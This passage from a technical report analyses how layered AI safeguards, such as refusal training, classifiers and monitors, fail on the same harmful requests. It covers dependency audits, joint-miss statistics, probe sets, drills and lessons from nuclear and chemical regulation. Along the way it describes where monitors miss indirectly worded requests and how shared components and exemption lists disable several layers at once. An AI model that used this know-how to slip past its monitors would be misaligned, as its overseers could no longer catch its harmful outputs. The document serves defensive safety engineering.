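The result of this encryption doesn't depend on the order of the keys, so a part that two providers share ends up as the same unreadable value on both lists. The providers learn how many parts they share but not which ones. INDaaS reports the answer as a Jaccard similarity:

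Jaccard similarity = parts on every list / distinct parts on all the lists together

Zhai compared the software packages behind four storage programs. Similarity between pairs ranged from 0.14 for MongoDB and CouchDB to 0.51 for Riak and MongoDB. With three providers and 100,000 parts per provider, the computation took each provider about 200 seconds.

An AI company could use the same method with a vendor of guard models, comparing base models, teacher models and datasets without either side disclosing them. However, INDaaS matches software by exact name and version, so a model and its fine-tuned descendant would count as unrelated unless the vendor also listed the base model. The similarity score also gives every part equal weight, so two layers that each need 50 parts and share one would score about 0.01, even if that one part can disable both.

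A vendor could also leave parts off its list to appear more independent. Zhai suggests that providers keep signed copies of the lists they submit, so that an authorised auditor can check them occasionally.

### Auditing every update

An audit at launch is of little use for a system that changes every week. In *Check before You Change* (2020), Zhai, Chen and colleagues pointed out that INDaaS needed about 35 hours to analyse a service with 30,528 components, while Google had reported 58 network updates a week. Their newer system, CloudCanary, reuses earlier results for the parts of the dependency graph that an update doesn't change and analyses only the rest. It audited updates to a service with nearly 1.2 million components within eight minutes. It can also propose repairs, such as moving one copy of a service to another server.

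Zhai and colleagues simulated a week of 52 updates at a large provider. INDaaS finished in time for one update, two faster systems for two each, and CloudCanary for all 52.

Speed matters less for AI safeguards, which have far fewer parts than a data centre. The more relevant test ran CloudCanary on records of over 300 real updates at a major provider, where it found at least 90 risk groups. The provider's operators, who were trained in reliability, confirmed that more than half were new to them. One update sent every request to an authentication service on a single machine. Another made a critical service's main and backup power depend on the same cluster, where a failure had already caused hours of downtime.

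About 4% of the findings in one category were false alarms, caused by errors in the tool that collected the dependencies. Nobody could count the shared dependencies CloudCanary missed. Even so, if trained operators were unaware of half the findings, an AI company shouldn't rely on its engineers' memory of how its safeguards fit together.

### Comparing layers with their records and with each other

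A drift-detection tool regularly compares a running system's settings with those declared in its configuration files. Terraform, for example, can list the differences before it changes anything. Such a tool would reveal that somebody had shortened a monitor's time limit by hand during an emergency and never restored it. It works best if the declared settings name exact versions. If a file specifies only the "latest" model, the running system still matches the file after the model changes, so the tool reports no difference.

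This comparison can't detect shared dependencies that are listed in the files, as in the translation example, so the company also has to compare the layers with one another. Suppose a classifier and a monitor each depend on 12 parts and share two of them, a gateway and a log store. Their Jaccard similarity is 2/22, or 0.09. If both then move to the same base model and the same synthetic dataset, they share four parts and the similarity rises to 4/20, or 0.20.

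Zhai mentions that people usually consider two sets significantly correlated at 0.75. An alarm set at that level would not go off for this change, although the new base model and dataset could give both layers the same blind spots. It would be more useful to send both teams the name of each newly shared part and let them decide whether it matters.

### Warnings from change records

Engineers save their changes in batches called commits, and their history shows which parts of a system tend to change together. *When correlation (or lack of it) can be causation* (2020) describes Rex, a tool that Microsoft uses widely. Rex learns which files developers usually change in the same commit, and warns a developer who changes one of them but not the others. A similar tool could warn a company that replaces a model without updating the monitor that reads the model's chain of thought.

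Safeguard teams also need the opposite warning, for layers that used to change separately and have started to change together. Several kinds of record could trigger it:

- One commit alters the settings of two layers.
- The same dataset appears in the training runs of two layers.
- One model version is the base of one layer and labels the training data of another.
- Two teams give the same complaint or incident as the reason for a change.

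Only the last of these would have caught the coursework example, where two teams relaxed their layers in the same place without sharing any component. It would also raise many false alarms, because a common complaint reaches many teams. An alarm is therefore a better reason to test the two layers together than to block the change.

These warnings depend on good records of where models and data came from. A fingerprint computed from a file's contents can identify an exact copy under another name, but it stops matching once somebody edits the dataset or trains the model further. Ghanem suggests one way to test whether models have shared data, which is to plant canaries in public sources. These are distinctive items that a model would be unlikely to know unless it had trained on them. A company could do the same internally by putting a different canary in each safeguard team's training set,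 then checking whether another team's model recognises it.

### Changing one input to see what responds

An experiment can show whether data actually goes where the records indicate it should. Redwood Research proposes one to check whether a model's reasoning has been accidentally exposed to the reward code. An engineer takes a finished training episode, replaces the chain of thought, leaves the actions and final answer unchanged, and scores the episode again. If the reward code doesn't receive the reasoning, the score should stay the same. Some graders give varying scores to identical input, so the engineer first has to score the original several times to learn how much variation is normal.

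The alternative is to read 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. This would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error but not the earlier, much rarer one. Redwood adds that representative samples are hard to get before the first full training run. It also suggests looking more closely at especially influential stages of training, such as the end, where even a few faulty episodes may affect behaviour.

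Sampling by task would also help, because the larger error was confined to a few kinds of task. If the code for one kind always exposes the reasoning, a single altered episode of that kind can reveal the fault, even if such tasks are rare in training. Redwood estimates that building a process to catch most faulty training tasks before use would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

OpenAI has built an automatic detector for this problem. According to Redwood's review of the incident, OpenAI scanned earlier training runs with it and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning. OpenAI then compared the rewards from graders with and without that access and found no easily measured difference.

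Such comparisons can miss small effects. Redwood points out that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. Suppose a grader's scores for the same episode typically vary by one point out of ten. Engineers would need about 1,600 scores for each version of the episode to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 points, and about 157,000 for a shift of 0.01 points. Even an effect that small might change what a model writes if the training run is large enough.

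Engineers can avoid this difficulty if they only want to know whether the grader has access to the reasoning. They can insert a unique phrase there and search for it in everything the grader receives. If the phrase turns up, the grader has access, whether or not the score changed.

Engineers could apply the same approach to deployed safeguards by garbling the translation service's output in a test copy of the system and checking which layers' decisions change. If the decisions of both the classifier and the account monitor change, both depend on the service, even if nobody recorded it. Zhai and colleagues used a related test to check CloudCanary's repairs. They shut down four random components in services redesigned to survive any five failures, and the services kept running.

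### Dependencies that these methods miss

A dependency graph contains only the dependencies that a person or tool has recorded. Zhai and colleagues give the example of two internet providers that use the same undersea cable without their customer's knowledge. If two vendors' classifiers were trained from the same undisclosed teacher model, that dependency would be equally hard to see. CloudCanary also can't analyse configuration files. This is a serious gap for safeguards because a configuration file may contain the exemption list or the switch that turns several of them off.

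The gates in these graphs also treat each part as either working or failed. A translation service that loses the meaning of one prompt in 1,000 is somewhere in between. A minimal cut set can therefore identify a part that could cause joint misses, but it doesn't show how many it would cause.

Too many warnings can be as much of a problem as too few. In one of Zhai's examples, the two highest-ranked risks are a network switch and libc6, a basic library that most Linux programs use. AI safeguards share many such parts, and engineers who receive an alarm about each one will soon stop reading the alarms. A company can remove some of these alarms by checking whether the model would keep answering if the part failed. A power cut stops the model along with its safeguards, so no unchecked answers get out, but a wrong entry in an exemption list leaves the model running, so unchecked answers can get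 out.

A judgement that an overlap is harmless can go out of date. Two classifiers may safely share processors until the company decides to let answers through when a classifier times out. The company would need to review its list of harmless overlaps whenever it changes what a layer does on failure.

Shared assumptions are the hardest to find. A graph can include the written policy that every layer needs, but the policy will then always appear as a cut set of one, whether or not it has a gap, so its owners have to review the policy itself to find gaps. An assumption that nobody wrote down, such as that attackers will ask for what they want in a single conversation, can't be entered in the graph. Finding it requires testing which harmful requests the layers miss.

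## Measuring whether safeguards miss the same cases

A company can measure the overlap between its safeguards by sending the same harmful requests to all of them and counting the ones that every layer misses. The coincident-failure ratio compares the result with what independence would predict:

coincident-failure ratio = observed joint miss rate / product of the layers' own miss rates

Independent layers have a ratio of 1. A higher ratio means that the layers' misses tend to coincide, and a lower one means that each layer tends to catch what the others miss. In the first section's table, two layers each missed 100 of 1,000 requests and came to share 60 of those misses. Independent layers would share 10 on average, so the ratio was 6. For two layers, the ratio also equals the second layer's miss rate on the cases the first missed (60%) divided by its miss rate on all cases (10%).

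Ghanem defined the ratio for a software builder and its verifier. The ratio can mislead on its own, partly because it has a ceiling, so it should always appear next to the joint miss rate. Layers can't jointly miss more cases than the best layer misses, so for two layers the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the weaker layer's miss rate. If the weaker layer misses half of all cases, even complete overlap gives a ratio of only 2.

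Second, the ratio can rise even when no safeguard has got worse. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught no harmful action that any group of three judges had missed. The number of harmful actions that got past the rules and three judges therefore stayed the same, while the predicted number fell by a fifth, so the ratio rose by a quarter.

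### Running every probe through every layer

A probe set is a collection of test cases that are known to be harmful or harmless. The measurement goes as follows:

1. Collect harmful probes for each kind of harm, along with similar harmless ones.
2. Send every probe to every layer, and let each layer reach its own verdict even if another has already blocked the request.
3. Record each verdict and the exact version of the layer that gave it.
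4. Calculate the joint miss rate and the ratio for each kind of harm, with their margins of error.
5. Repeat this after any change to any layer.

Most of these steps follow Ghanem's protocol for software. He wants a separate ratio for each type of flaw because a verifier might be independent of the builder on memory errors but correlated with it on authorisation logic. He also wants some test flaws to come from a source other than the builder. Similarly, safeguard probes should not all come from one team's training data, because that would make the team's layer look better than it is.

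The second step takes some engineering because production systems usually stop at the first block. A classifier that reads answers also has nothing to classify if the model refuses, so the company can have a copy of the model without refusal training write the answers in a closed test system. An account monitor has to be tested on whole scripted campaigns, since a single prompt gives it little evidence.

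The result also depends on what counts as a miss. Yang's judges could answer "review", which passes the action to a person. One judge did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. This choice changed five of Yang's conclusions. A company whose reviewers read only some of their alerts should calculate the ratio both ways.

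Versions need to be recorded because they can change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field naming the model that had responded. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests on a schedule, which would also catch unannounced changes by a supplier.

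Ghanem warns that an attacker who learns the probe set can optimise against it, so a company should keep the set secret and rotate it. It should do this for its own safeguard teams too, because if they train on the probes, their measured misses will fall faster than their real ones. When the company replaces part of the set, it should run the old and new probes side by side once, so that it can tell whether a change in the results comes from the probes or from the layers.

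### What shared tests have found

Yang ran all five layers on the same 560 harmful actions. The table counts a referral to a person as a catch.

| Pair | Misses of each layer | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 59 and 59 | 6.2 | 29 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus | 95 and 59 | 10.0 | 49 | 4.9 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 9 | 1.1 |
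| Rules and Claude Opus | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 7 | 0.9 |

A judge from another company, DeepSeek, overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude judges did with each other. The rules seem to have added a different kind of check, although they missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection they weren't written for. Nobody in this experiment adapted attacks to the layers.

A ratio near 1 doesn't prove independence. Yang decided in advance how close to independence two layers had to be to pass the test, and none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed. For three of them, 560 cases were too few for the pairing to pass even if the layers had been perfectly independent. Yang therefore concludes only that the test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges.

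*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared Gemma-4-31B's refusals with the verdicts of seven monitors on 647 harmful requests. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions but only 12 of the blunt ones. Indirect versions were also harder for the monitors to catch, and each monitor caught a smaller share of the requests the model answered than of those it refused.

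Karne's figures allow a rough calculation of the ratio for refusals and one of the monitors, Llama Guard 3. It is nearly 3 for direct wording and only about 1.1 for indirect wording. The ratio for indirect wording is low because the monitor misses about 85% of all indirect requests, so the ratio would stay below 1.2 even if the monitor missed every indirect request that the model answers. Protection is still worst for indirect requests, because the monitor misses 96% of those that the model answers.

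A fair comparison between sets of layers requires harmless probes to measure false alarms. Karne found that the best single monitor let through 153 of 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. All seven monitors together let through 184, because keeping their combined false alarm rate at 1% made each one less sensitive.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people use "failing together" for three things. Two layers may be vulnerable to the same kinds of harm when someone attacks each separately, they may miss the same prompts, or an attacker may get through the assembled system. The coincident-failure ratio measures whether layers miss the same prompts, which doesn't establish whether an attacker can get through the assembled system. Their seven assembled layers refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, although tests of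 one layer at a time had predicted 60%. Some layers change what the others receive, so a company also has to test the whole system.

It matters to record each layer's own verdict, as well as whether a harmful answer came out. In one study, two layers seemed to fail together perfectly when judged only by the final answer. Neither had blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both let through whatever the model was willing to answer.

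### How many probes it takes

Joint misses are rare when the layers are good, so measuring them takes many probes. Suppose each layer misses 5% of harmful requests and the company knows these rates exactly. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a given rise in joint misses, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the layers are independent. The usual formula is:

probes needed = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

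Here p₀ is the joint miss rate under independence and p₁ is the higher rate that the test should detect. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Change to detect | Layers | p₀ | p₁ | Harmful probes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint misses double | 2 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 3,200 |
| Joint misses double | 3 | 0.0125% | 0.025% | 64,000 |
| Beta factor of 2% | 2 | 0.25% | 0.34% | 21,000 |
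| Beta factor of 2% | 3 | 0.0125% | 0.11% | 2,200 |

With 3,200 probes, two independent layers would jointly miss about 8, and the company would raise an alarm at 13. The three-layer test needs twenty times as many probes to reach the same expected number of joint misses. Yang's pairs of rules and a judge also had about 8 expected joint misses, roughly enough to detect a doubling.

The formula assumes that the number of joint misses follows a normal distribution, which is only roughly true for counts this small. If the layers were independent, an alarm set at 13 joint misses would actually go off 6.4% of the time. An exact calculation raises the first two figures to about 3,600 and 73,000.

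The last two rows describe the same fault. A beta factor of 2%, meaning that a common cause accounts for 2% of each layer's misses, gives any two layers a ratio of only 1.36. A company that tested its layers in pairs would need about 21,000 probes to notice this, although all three layers would already be missing the same case nine times as often as they would if they were independent. Counting triple misses directly takes only about 2,700 probes, with an alarm as soon as two of them get past all three layers. This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the normal approximation is poor for so few events. Either test works only if the probes are exposed to the common cause. For example, probes sent from an ordinary test account would never reveal a faulty exemption list.

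Errors in the single-layer rates also affect the ratio. If the company estimates that each layer misses 5% of the probes but the true rate is 5.5%, independent layers will appear to have a ratio of 1.21 instead of 1. The company should measure these rates on the same kind of cases rather than take them from an older test.

Labelling errors can cause a similar problem. The automated grader that Alotaibi and Ahmed used changed its verdict on whether an answer was harmful in 4.7% of repeated calls with identical text. That is many times the joint miss rate here, but if a test produces only 8 or 16 joint misses, a person can check each one.

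Using harder probes reduces the number needed. If each layer missed 20% of them, about 190 would be enough to detect a doubling. But the result would apply only to hard requests, and it would leave out the overlap that arises because some requests are harder than others. Rewording the same request ten times doesn't produce ten independent probes, so Karne calculated margins of error by request instead of by version.

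A company can also save work on an expensive layer such as human review. It can run 3,200 probes through the classifier and give the reviewers only the 160 or so that the classifier misses. If the reviewers' overall miss rate is already known to be 5%, the company can detect whether they miss these probes at twice that rate just as well as if they had read all 3,200.

These figures apply to one kind of harm. Testing two layers against ten kinds would take 32,000 probes, and even if the layers were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

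### Why live traffic is not enough

Live traffic contains far more harmful requests than any probe set, but there is no record of the ones that every layer misses. Reading a random sample of the requests the layers allowed is rarely a practical way to find them. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and two layers jointly miss 0.25% of those, reviewers would have to read about 32 million requests to find eight that both layers missed.

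Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals they can't see. They catch and mark some, release them, and catch a second group. If few of the second group have marks, the population must be large. This method, called capture–recapture, can be applied to two safeguards that both check all the traffic:

estimated joint misses = (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both

The formula assumes that the two layers catch cases independently, but the company wants to find out whether they do. The table applies it to the earlier example of 1,000 harmful requests, with both layers missing 100.

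| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both layers | 810 | 860 |
| Caught only by refusal training | 90 | 40 |
| Caught only by the classifier | 90 | 40 |
| Missed by both | 10 | 60 |
| Capture–recapture estimate of joint misses | 10 | 2 |

As the two layers start to miss the same requests, the number that both miss rises from 10 to 60, while the estimate falls from 10 to 2. A dashboard built on this formula would show the safeguards improving. With a third layer, statisticians can allow for overlap between pairs of layers, but they still have to assume something about the cases all three miss.

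Live traffic is still useful for choosing probes. Requests that only one layer caught are good candidates, because a small change to that layer could cause every layer to miss them.

### Disabling a layer on purpose

Cloud engineers test redundancy by deliberately breaking things, a practice called fault injection. Netflix made it famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live service during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

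A drill for AI safeguards could disable the classifier in a test copy of the system and send the usual probes to the remaining layers. If the account monitor's miss rate rises from 5% to 15%, the monitor was relying on the classifier in some way. Engineers can then restore the classifier and disable something it depends on, such as the log store, to see how many layers get worse. The drill should also record how long people take to notice. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on some platforms for about eleven months, and a drill that went unnoticed for a day would have been a useful warning that an outage could be missed.

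Drills find faults that stop a layer from working, but not blind spots that layers share, because two layers that miss the same disguised request are both working normally. Turning off a safeguard in the live product is riskier than turning off a server, so most of these drills should be run in a test copy. The copy must have the same switches and exemptions as the real system, or it will pass drills that the real system would fail.

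Experience with cloud systems suggests that drills help mainly with the failures they cover. Facebook had never practised losing its backbone network before its 2021 outage, and the generator fault at Google's UK data centre appeared only during repairs. A company should therefore repeat some drills during maintenance and while another layer is working at reduced capacity.

Human reviewers need a different kind of drill, because a lack of reported problems doesn't show whether they are still checking carefully. Ghanem suggests planting known faults among their cases and tracking how many they catch. He also wants reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, since they may otherwise adopt its mistakes. He doesn't consider someone to be reviewing if they never overrule a machine known to make errors.

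### Following the ratio over time

A company that tests after every change will get some false alarms by chance. With 50 changes a year and a 5% false alarm rate per test, it should expect two or three a year even if nothing is wrong. Factories deal with this with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm only when it moves outside its usual range.

Suppose the company sends 800 new harmful probes each week to two layers that each miss 5% of them. If the layers' misses are independent, about two probes a week get past both. A simple chart with the usual limit of three standard deviations raises an alarm when seven or more get past both in a week. This produces a false alarm about once in four years, but if joint misses double, the alarm takes nine weeks on average.

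A cumulative chart is faster because it includes the counts from earlier weeks. Each week the company adds the number of joint misses to a running total and subtracts three, never letting the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches five. Weeks with 4, 5, 4 and 5 joint misses bring the total to 1, 3, 4 and 6, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week although no single week looked alarming. On average, this chart detects a doubling in about five weeks and gives a false alarm about every three and a half years.

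These limits depend on the layers' own miss rates. If a better classifier halves its misses, the expected number of joint misses also halves, and the company must recalculate the limits or it will overlook a rise in the ratio. It should also chart joint misses separately, so that it isn't alarmed when the ratio rises only because one layer has improved. If the layers already overlapped when the chart began, the company can use their existing ratio as the baseline, but it should not assume that level is safe just because it is stable.

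The weekly probes have to be new, since a layer that always gives the same verdict on the same text would produce the same misses every week. A second, fixed set is better for judging a particular change. For example, eight probes might start getting past both layers after an update while one stops. If new and vanished misses were equally likely, there would be about a 2% chance that at least eight of the nine changes were new misses. Engineers also get a list of the eight requests, which is more useful to them than a ratio.

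### What laboratories and evaluators publish

Laboratories and evaluators publish a kind of joint miss rate whenever they report an end-to-end test. SecureBio's result for Astra, for example, means that 17.1% of the requests it should refuse got past every layer that could have blocked them. But outsiders can't calculate the ratio without each layer's miss rate on the same requests.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 comes closer. It allowed the earlier estimate of a ratio of about 4 for the prompt and answer checks, but both checks belong to one monitoring system. The score correlations in *Constitutional Classifiers++* can't replace the ratio, because two classifiers whose scores differ on most requests can still miss the same few harmful ones.

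Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to regularly publish joint miss rates for refusal training, classifiers and monitors on the same set of probes, though their many long system cards may contain an isolated figure. The clearest examples come from outside researchers such as Yang, who released every layer's verdict on every case but withheld the dangerous text. A laboratory could do the same with its own layers. Or it could reveal very little to an attacker by publishing just four totals for each pair of layers: the cases caught by both, only the first, only the second, and neither.

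## Keeping layers separate as they change, and what it costs

A weekly chart of joint misses can show that two safeguards have started to miss the same requests, but someone still has to undo the change that caused it. In most of the examples so far, no team had both a reason and the authority to do that. A company can fix this by making one person or small group responsible for the joint miss rate, just as each team is responsible for its own layer's rate. This owner tests all the layers on the shared probe sets and can delay a release. The owner should not also manage one of the layers, because they would then be judging their own work.

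Organisational separation can't replace the work of keeping the layers themselves separate. Ghanem describes an engineering standard, IEEE 1012, that treats reviewers as independent if they are separate from the developer in technical work, management and funding. He objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

### Controlling changes to the layers

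The owner can't study every change in detail, so the company needs a rule for choosing which ones to study. One sensible rule is to require a joint review of any change that touches two layers, for example by changing both layers' settings or by making one use a part that the other already uses. Someone from each affected team then considers which harmful requests could now get past both. This rule would have caught the shared translation service but missed the coursework example, where each change touched only one layer.

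Repeating the joint probe test after every model update can fill that gap if the probes include enough coursework requests. This includes updates to the guarded model, because they change its refusals and may change the reasoning that a monitor reads.

Staggered releases limit the damage from faults that the tests miss. Suppose two layers train on the same new dataset, which gives both the same blind spot, and the company needs 30 days to notice. If it updates both layers on the same day, they share the blind spot for 30 days. If it updates the second layer two weeks after the first, they share it for 16 days. If it finds the fault within ten days, the fault never reaches the second layer. Staggering also makes diagnosis easier, because only one layer has changed recently, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody ever finds.

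The classifier's settings and the monitor's settings can be kept in separate systems, with different passwords and release schedules, so that one error like Google's blank quota policy can't weaken both. But an engineer tired of entering every exemption twice can easily undo this separation by writing a script that copies the list from one system to the other.

At least one check should not be a learned model, so that it doesn't inherit a model's blind spots. It could be a fixed list of tools an agent may use, or a sandbox without a network connection. Ghanem argues that fixed analysis tools and formal proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. He reserves three jobs for people: deciding what the system should be required to do, taking responsibility for it, and stopping it when every internal check may be compromised.

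### Independent layers in chemical plants

Some industries already require companies to justify the independence of their protections. IEC 61511 is an international standard for the automatic systems that shut down a refinery or chemical plant when something goes wrong. A typical plant has an ordinary control system, alarms that prompt operators to act, a separate shutdown system and mechanical devices such as relief valves.

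The original 2003 standard requires designers to assess failures that could affect several of these layers at once, including failures the layers share with the ordinary control system. Such failures must be sufficiently unlikely compared with the protection the plant needs. Designers must consider diversity and physical separation, and the assessment can be numerical or a reasoned argument. One of the standard's examples is whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the shutdown system's sensors.

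Even a rare shared failure matters here. If two independent layers would both fail in one emergency out of 1,000, a plugged pipe that disables both in two out of 1,000 nearly triples that rate.

The standard also limits how much a company may rely on a layer that doesn't meet its requirements. If the ordinary control system hasn't been built to the standard, designers can't credit it with reducing risk by a factor of ten or more, however well it seems to perform. An AI company could similarly limit how much it relies on a classifier that nobody has tested together with the other layers.

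The rules on modifying a shutdown system are more detailed than anything the AI companies have published about their safeguards. Before making a change, the plant's staff must analyse its effect on safety and get authorisation. If the change affects safety, they must redo the design process from the earliest stage it touches. They must record the reason for the change and test both the modified and unmodified parts. Only a like-for-like replacement is exempt, and a new version of a language model would hardly count as one, even if it kept the same name and interface.

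A plant should also check whether a change elsewhere makes dangerous situations more frequent or creates new kinds, since either can make an unchanged shutdown system inadequate. The equivalent change for AI is making the guarded model more capable, which may attract new kinds of attack while the classifiers stay the same. A plant's designers must also specify how staff will clear any override that disables a protection. A similar rule might have led Anthropic to find its internal flag sooner.

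The 2016 edition of the standard, published by the IEC, still has a clause on preventing common-cause failures. There is less evidence that the rules work. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *New IEC 61511 requirements* says that most users had misunderstood, misapplied or ignored some of the basic requirements, and cites the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. A fuel gauge there had stuck, and a separate switch meant to prevent overfilling didn't work. One accident can't show what most users do, but it does show that a plant can have two separate protections installed when neither works.

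### Diversity in nuclear controls

Digital controls have made common-cause failure a more pressing problem for nuclear plants. A reactor has several redundant channels that can each trigger a shutdown, and if all of them run the same program, one hidden defect can disable them together.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how the agency's staff should judge a plant's defences against common-cause failures. For each failure the analysis considers, the applicant must show that the plant can reasonably prevent it or limit its effects, or that it adds little to the overall risk. An applicant who can't do so must provide a different means of protection and document why the same fault is unlikely to disable it.

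An applicant can rule out a common-cause failure by showing that the system is diverse enough. This requires evidence that:

- each diverse part can perform the safety function by itself;
- the parts don't rely on common components, and the same fault can't disable them;
- they don't share resources, such as power supplies or memory, whose failure would endanger the plant;
- they don't share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all;
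- each part is reliable in the conditions where the plant would need it;
- the operator checks periodically that each part still works.

The condition on tools would probably be the hardest for AI safeguards to meet, because teams at one company tend to use the same software to train, test and release their models. Instead of relying on diversity, the applicant can test the system exhaustively, covering every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program's logic, but nobody could do this for a language model.

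There is a method for scoring diversity, but the NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that applicants shouldn't rely on it alone. The agency also believes that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely these failures are. AI companies have an advantage because they can send thousands of probes through their safeguards and count how often the layers miss the same one.

A plant's operator can make many changes without asking the regulator. It can usually replace an analogue recorder with a digital one, for example, if this doesn't connect systems that used to be separate. But under guidance from the NRC (2018), a change that reduces redundancy, diversity, separation or independence needs approval beforehand. If a plant combines two functions in one digital device, its engineers should examine whether a single fault could now stop both.

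The NRC clarified its guidance because inspectors found that plants had been carrying out and documenting their engineering evaluations inconsistently. This finding doesn't show how many accidents the rules have prevented. That would be hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and no comparable group of US plants operates without the rules.

The demand for diversity has had drawbacks. Some operators put off digital upgrades because of the common-cause problem and kept ageing analogue equipment running, even as suppliers and spare parts became scarcer. In 2022, NRC staff asked the agency's commissioners to let plants use risk analysis to justify leaving out a second, different automatic system. The commissioners agreed the next year, with edits.

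The NRC may relax its guidance on digital upgrades further. The 2018 guidance was not meant for replacing the systems that shut down a reactor or start its emergency equipment. A November 2026 draft removes wording that seemed to stop plants from changing these systems without prior approval, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The NRC said the old wording "gave a mistaken impression". Plants would still have to address common-cause failures in software. The NRC seems to have concluded that a rule can reduce safety by discouraging better equipment, but the draft is open for comment and could change.

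### What AI rules ask for

Ee and colleagues recommended in 2023 that AI developers use multiple independent measures for their most important kinds of safety and security work. The main rules since then call for safeguards, and sometimes for several layers, but are much less explicit about independence.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise appropriate safeguards that are robust against attack, and the Code gives refusal training and filters as examples. A signatory has to update its report on a model if something seriously undermines the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

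California's SB 53, most of which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law mostly leaves the choice of safeguards to them.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a series of layers around the company's riskier models, each designed to catch attempts that got past the earlier ones. It also required attack tests to show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to succeed consistently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied on internal reports about whether safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relied on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptably low.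 Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may require more.

| Rule | Asks for several layers | Asks for evidence that they fail independently | Asks for new evidence after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Depends on the risk | Yes | Yes, if the change affects safety |
| US nuclear guidance | Yes | Yes, for significant risks | Yes, with prior approval if independence falls |
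| EU Code (2025) | Gives examples | Not explicitly | About the overall risk |
| SB 53 | Leaves it to the developer | Not explicitly | A report on new or substantially modified models |
| Anthropic's policy (2025) | Yes | Not explicitly; it tests the whole stack | New capability tests for notably stronger models |

The gap is smaller than the third column suggests, because a good attack test on the whole stack measures joint misses directly. The last column matters more, because a company could release a model with excellent test results and then lose much of the protection they measured through small updates to its classifiers and monitors. Whether this would trigger a new report under the EU Code or SB 53 depends on how the company judges the updates, and each one may seem too minor to require a report.

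A legal requirement that layers be independent could also backfire if companies met it by buying from two vendors whose products miss the same requests. A better rule would limit how often the layers miss the same harmful request and require a new test after any change other than swapping a component for an equivalent one. Regulators would then have to decide which harmful requests to test.

### Complexity and delay

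The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can cause accidents in complex systems, because they add parts that interact in ways nobody expected. He discussed the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a metal plate added as a safety feature came loose in 1966, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

John Downer, who studies aviation safety, argued in *When Failure Is an Option* (2009) that backups need other parts to detect failures and switch between them, and that those parts can fail too. Engineers could add backups for these parts, but the new backups would have the same problem. AI safeguards also need such parts, including the gateway that sends requests to each layer and the software that combines the layers' verdicts.

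An extra safeguard can also cause harm by acting when it shouldn't. If a monitor stops an AI agent halfway through moving a company's database, the data may end up in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. The nuclear guidance treats unwanted activation as a failure in its own right, and warns that a partial activation with a false signal of success may take operators longer to correct than a complete failure.

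Perrow's theory doesn't give the number of layers beyond which adding another does more harm than good. A classifier that only blocks text has fewer ways to cause an accident than a metal plate in a reactor, but his warning applies to AI agents that control other systems. Adding layers may also make people less careful because, as Sagan points out, they trust the other layers.

Downer's later work attributes much of the reliability of modern airliners to long experience with designs that change slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, so how well one set of layers performed is weak evidence of how well the next will. The companies have to choose between making changes less often and testing much more.

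Joint reviews also delay urgent fixes. Suppose a new jailbreak lets through 1,000 harmful requests a day, and the classifier team has a patch that stops them. Testing the patch with the other layers takes two days, during which another 2,000 requests get through. Suppose the patch also has a 5% chance of creating a shared blind spot that lets through 100 harmful requests a day. If the company skips the test and would take 90 days to find a blind spot, the expected number of harmful requests let through by the blind spot is 450. If it releases the patch at once and tests within a week, the expected number is 35.

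The company should release this patch before running the joint test. For a routine update that would stop ten harmful requests a day, a two-day delay would let through only 20, so it is better to test first. These numbers are invented, but a company could estimate its own and use them to write an emergency procedure. The procedure should include a deadline for the joint test, because people easily forget a temporary exception once the emergency is over.

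### When one strong layer is the better purchase

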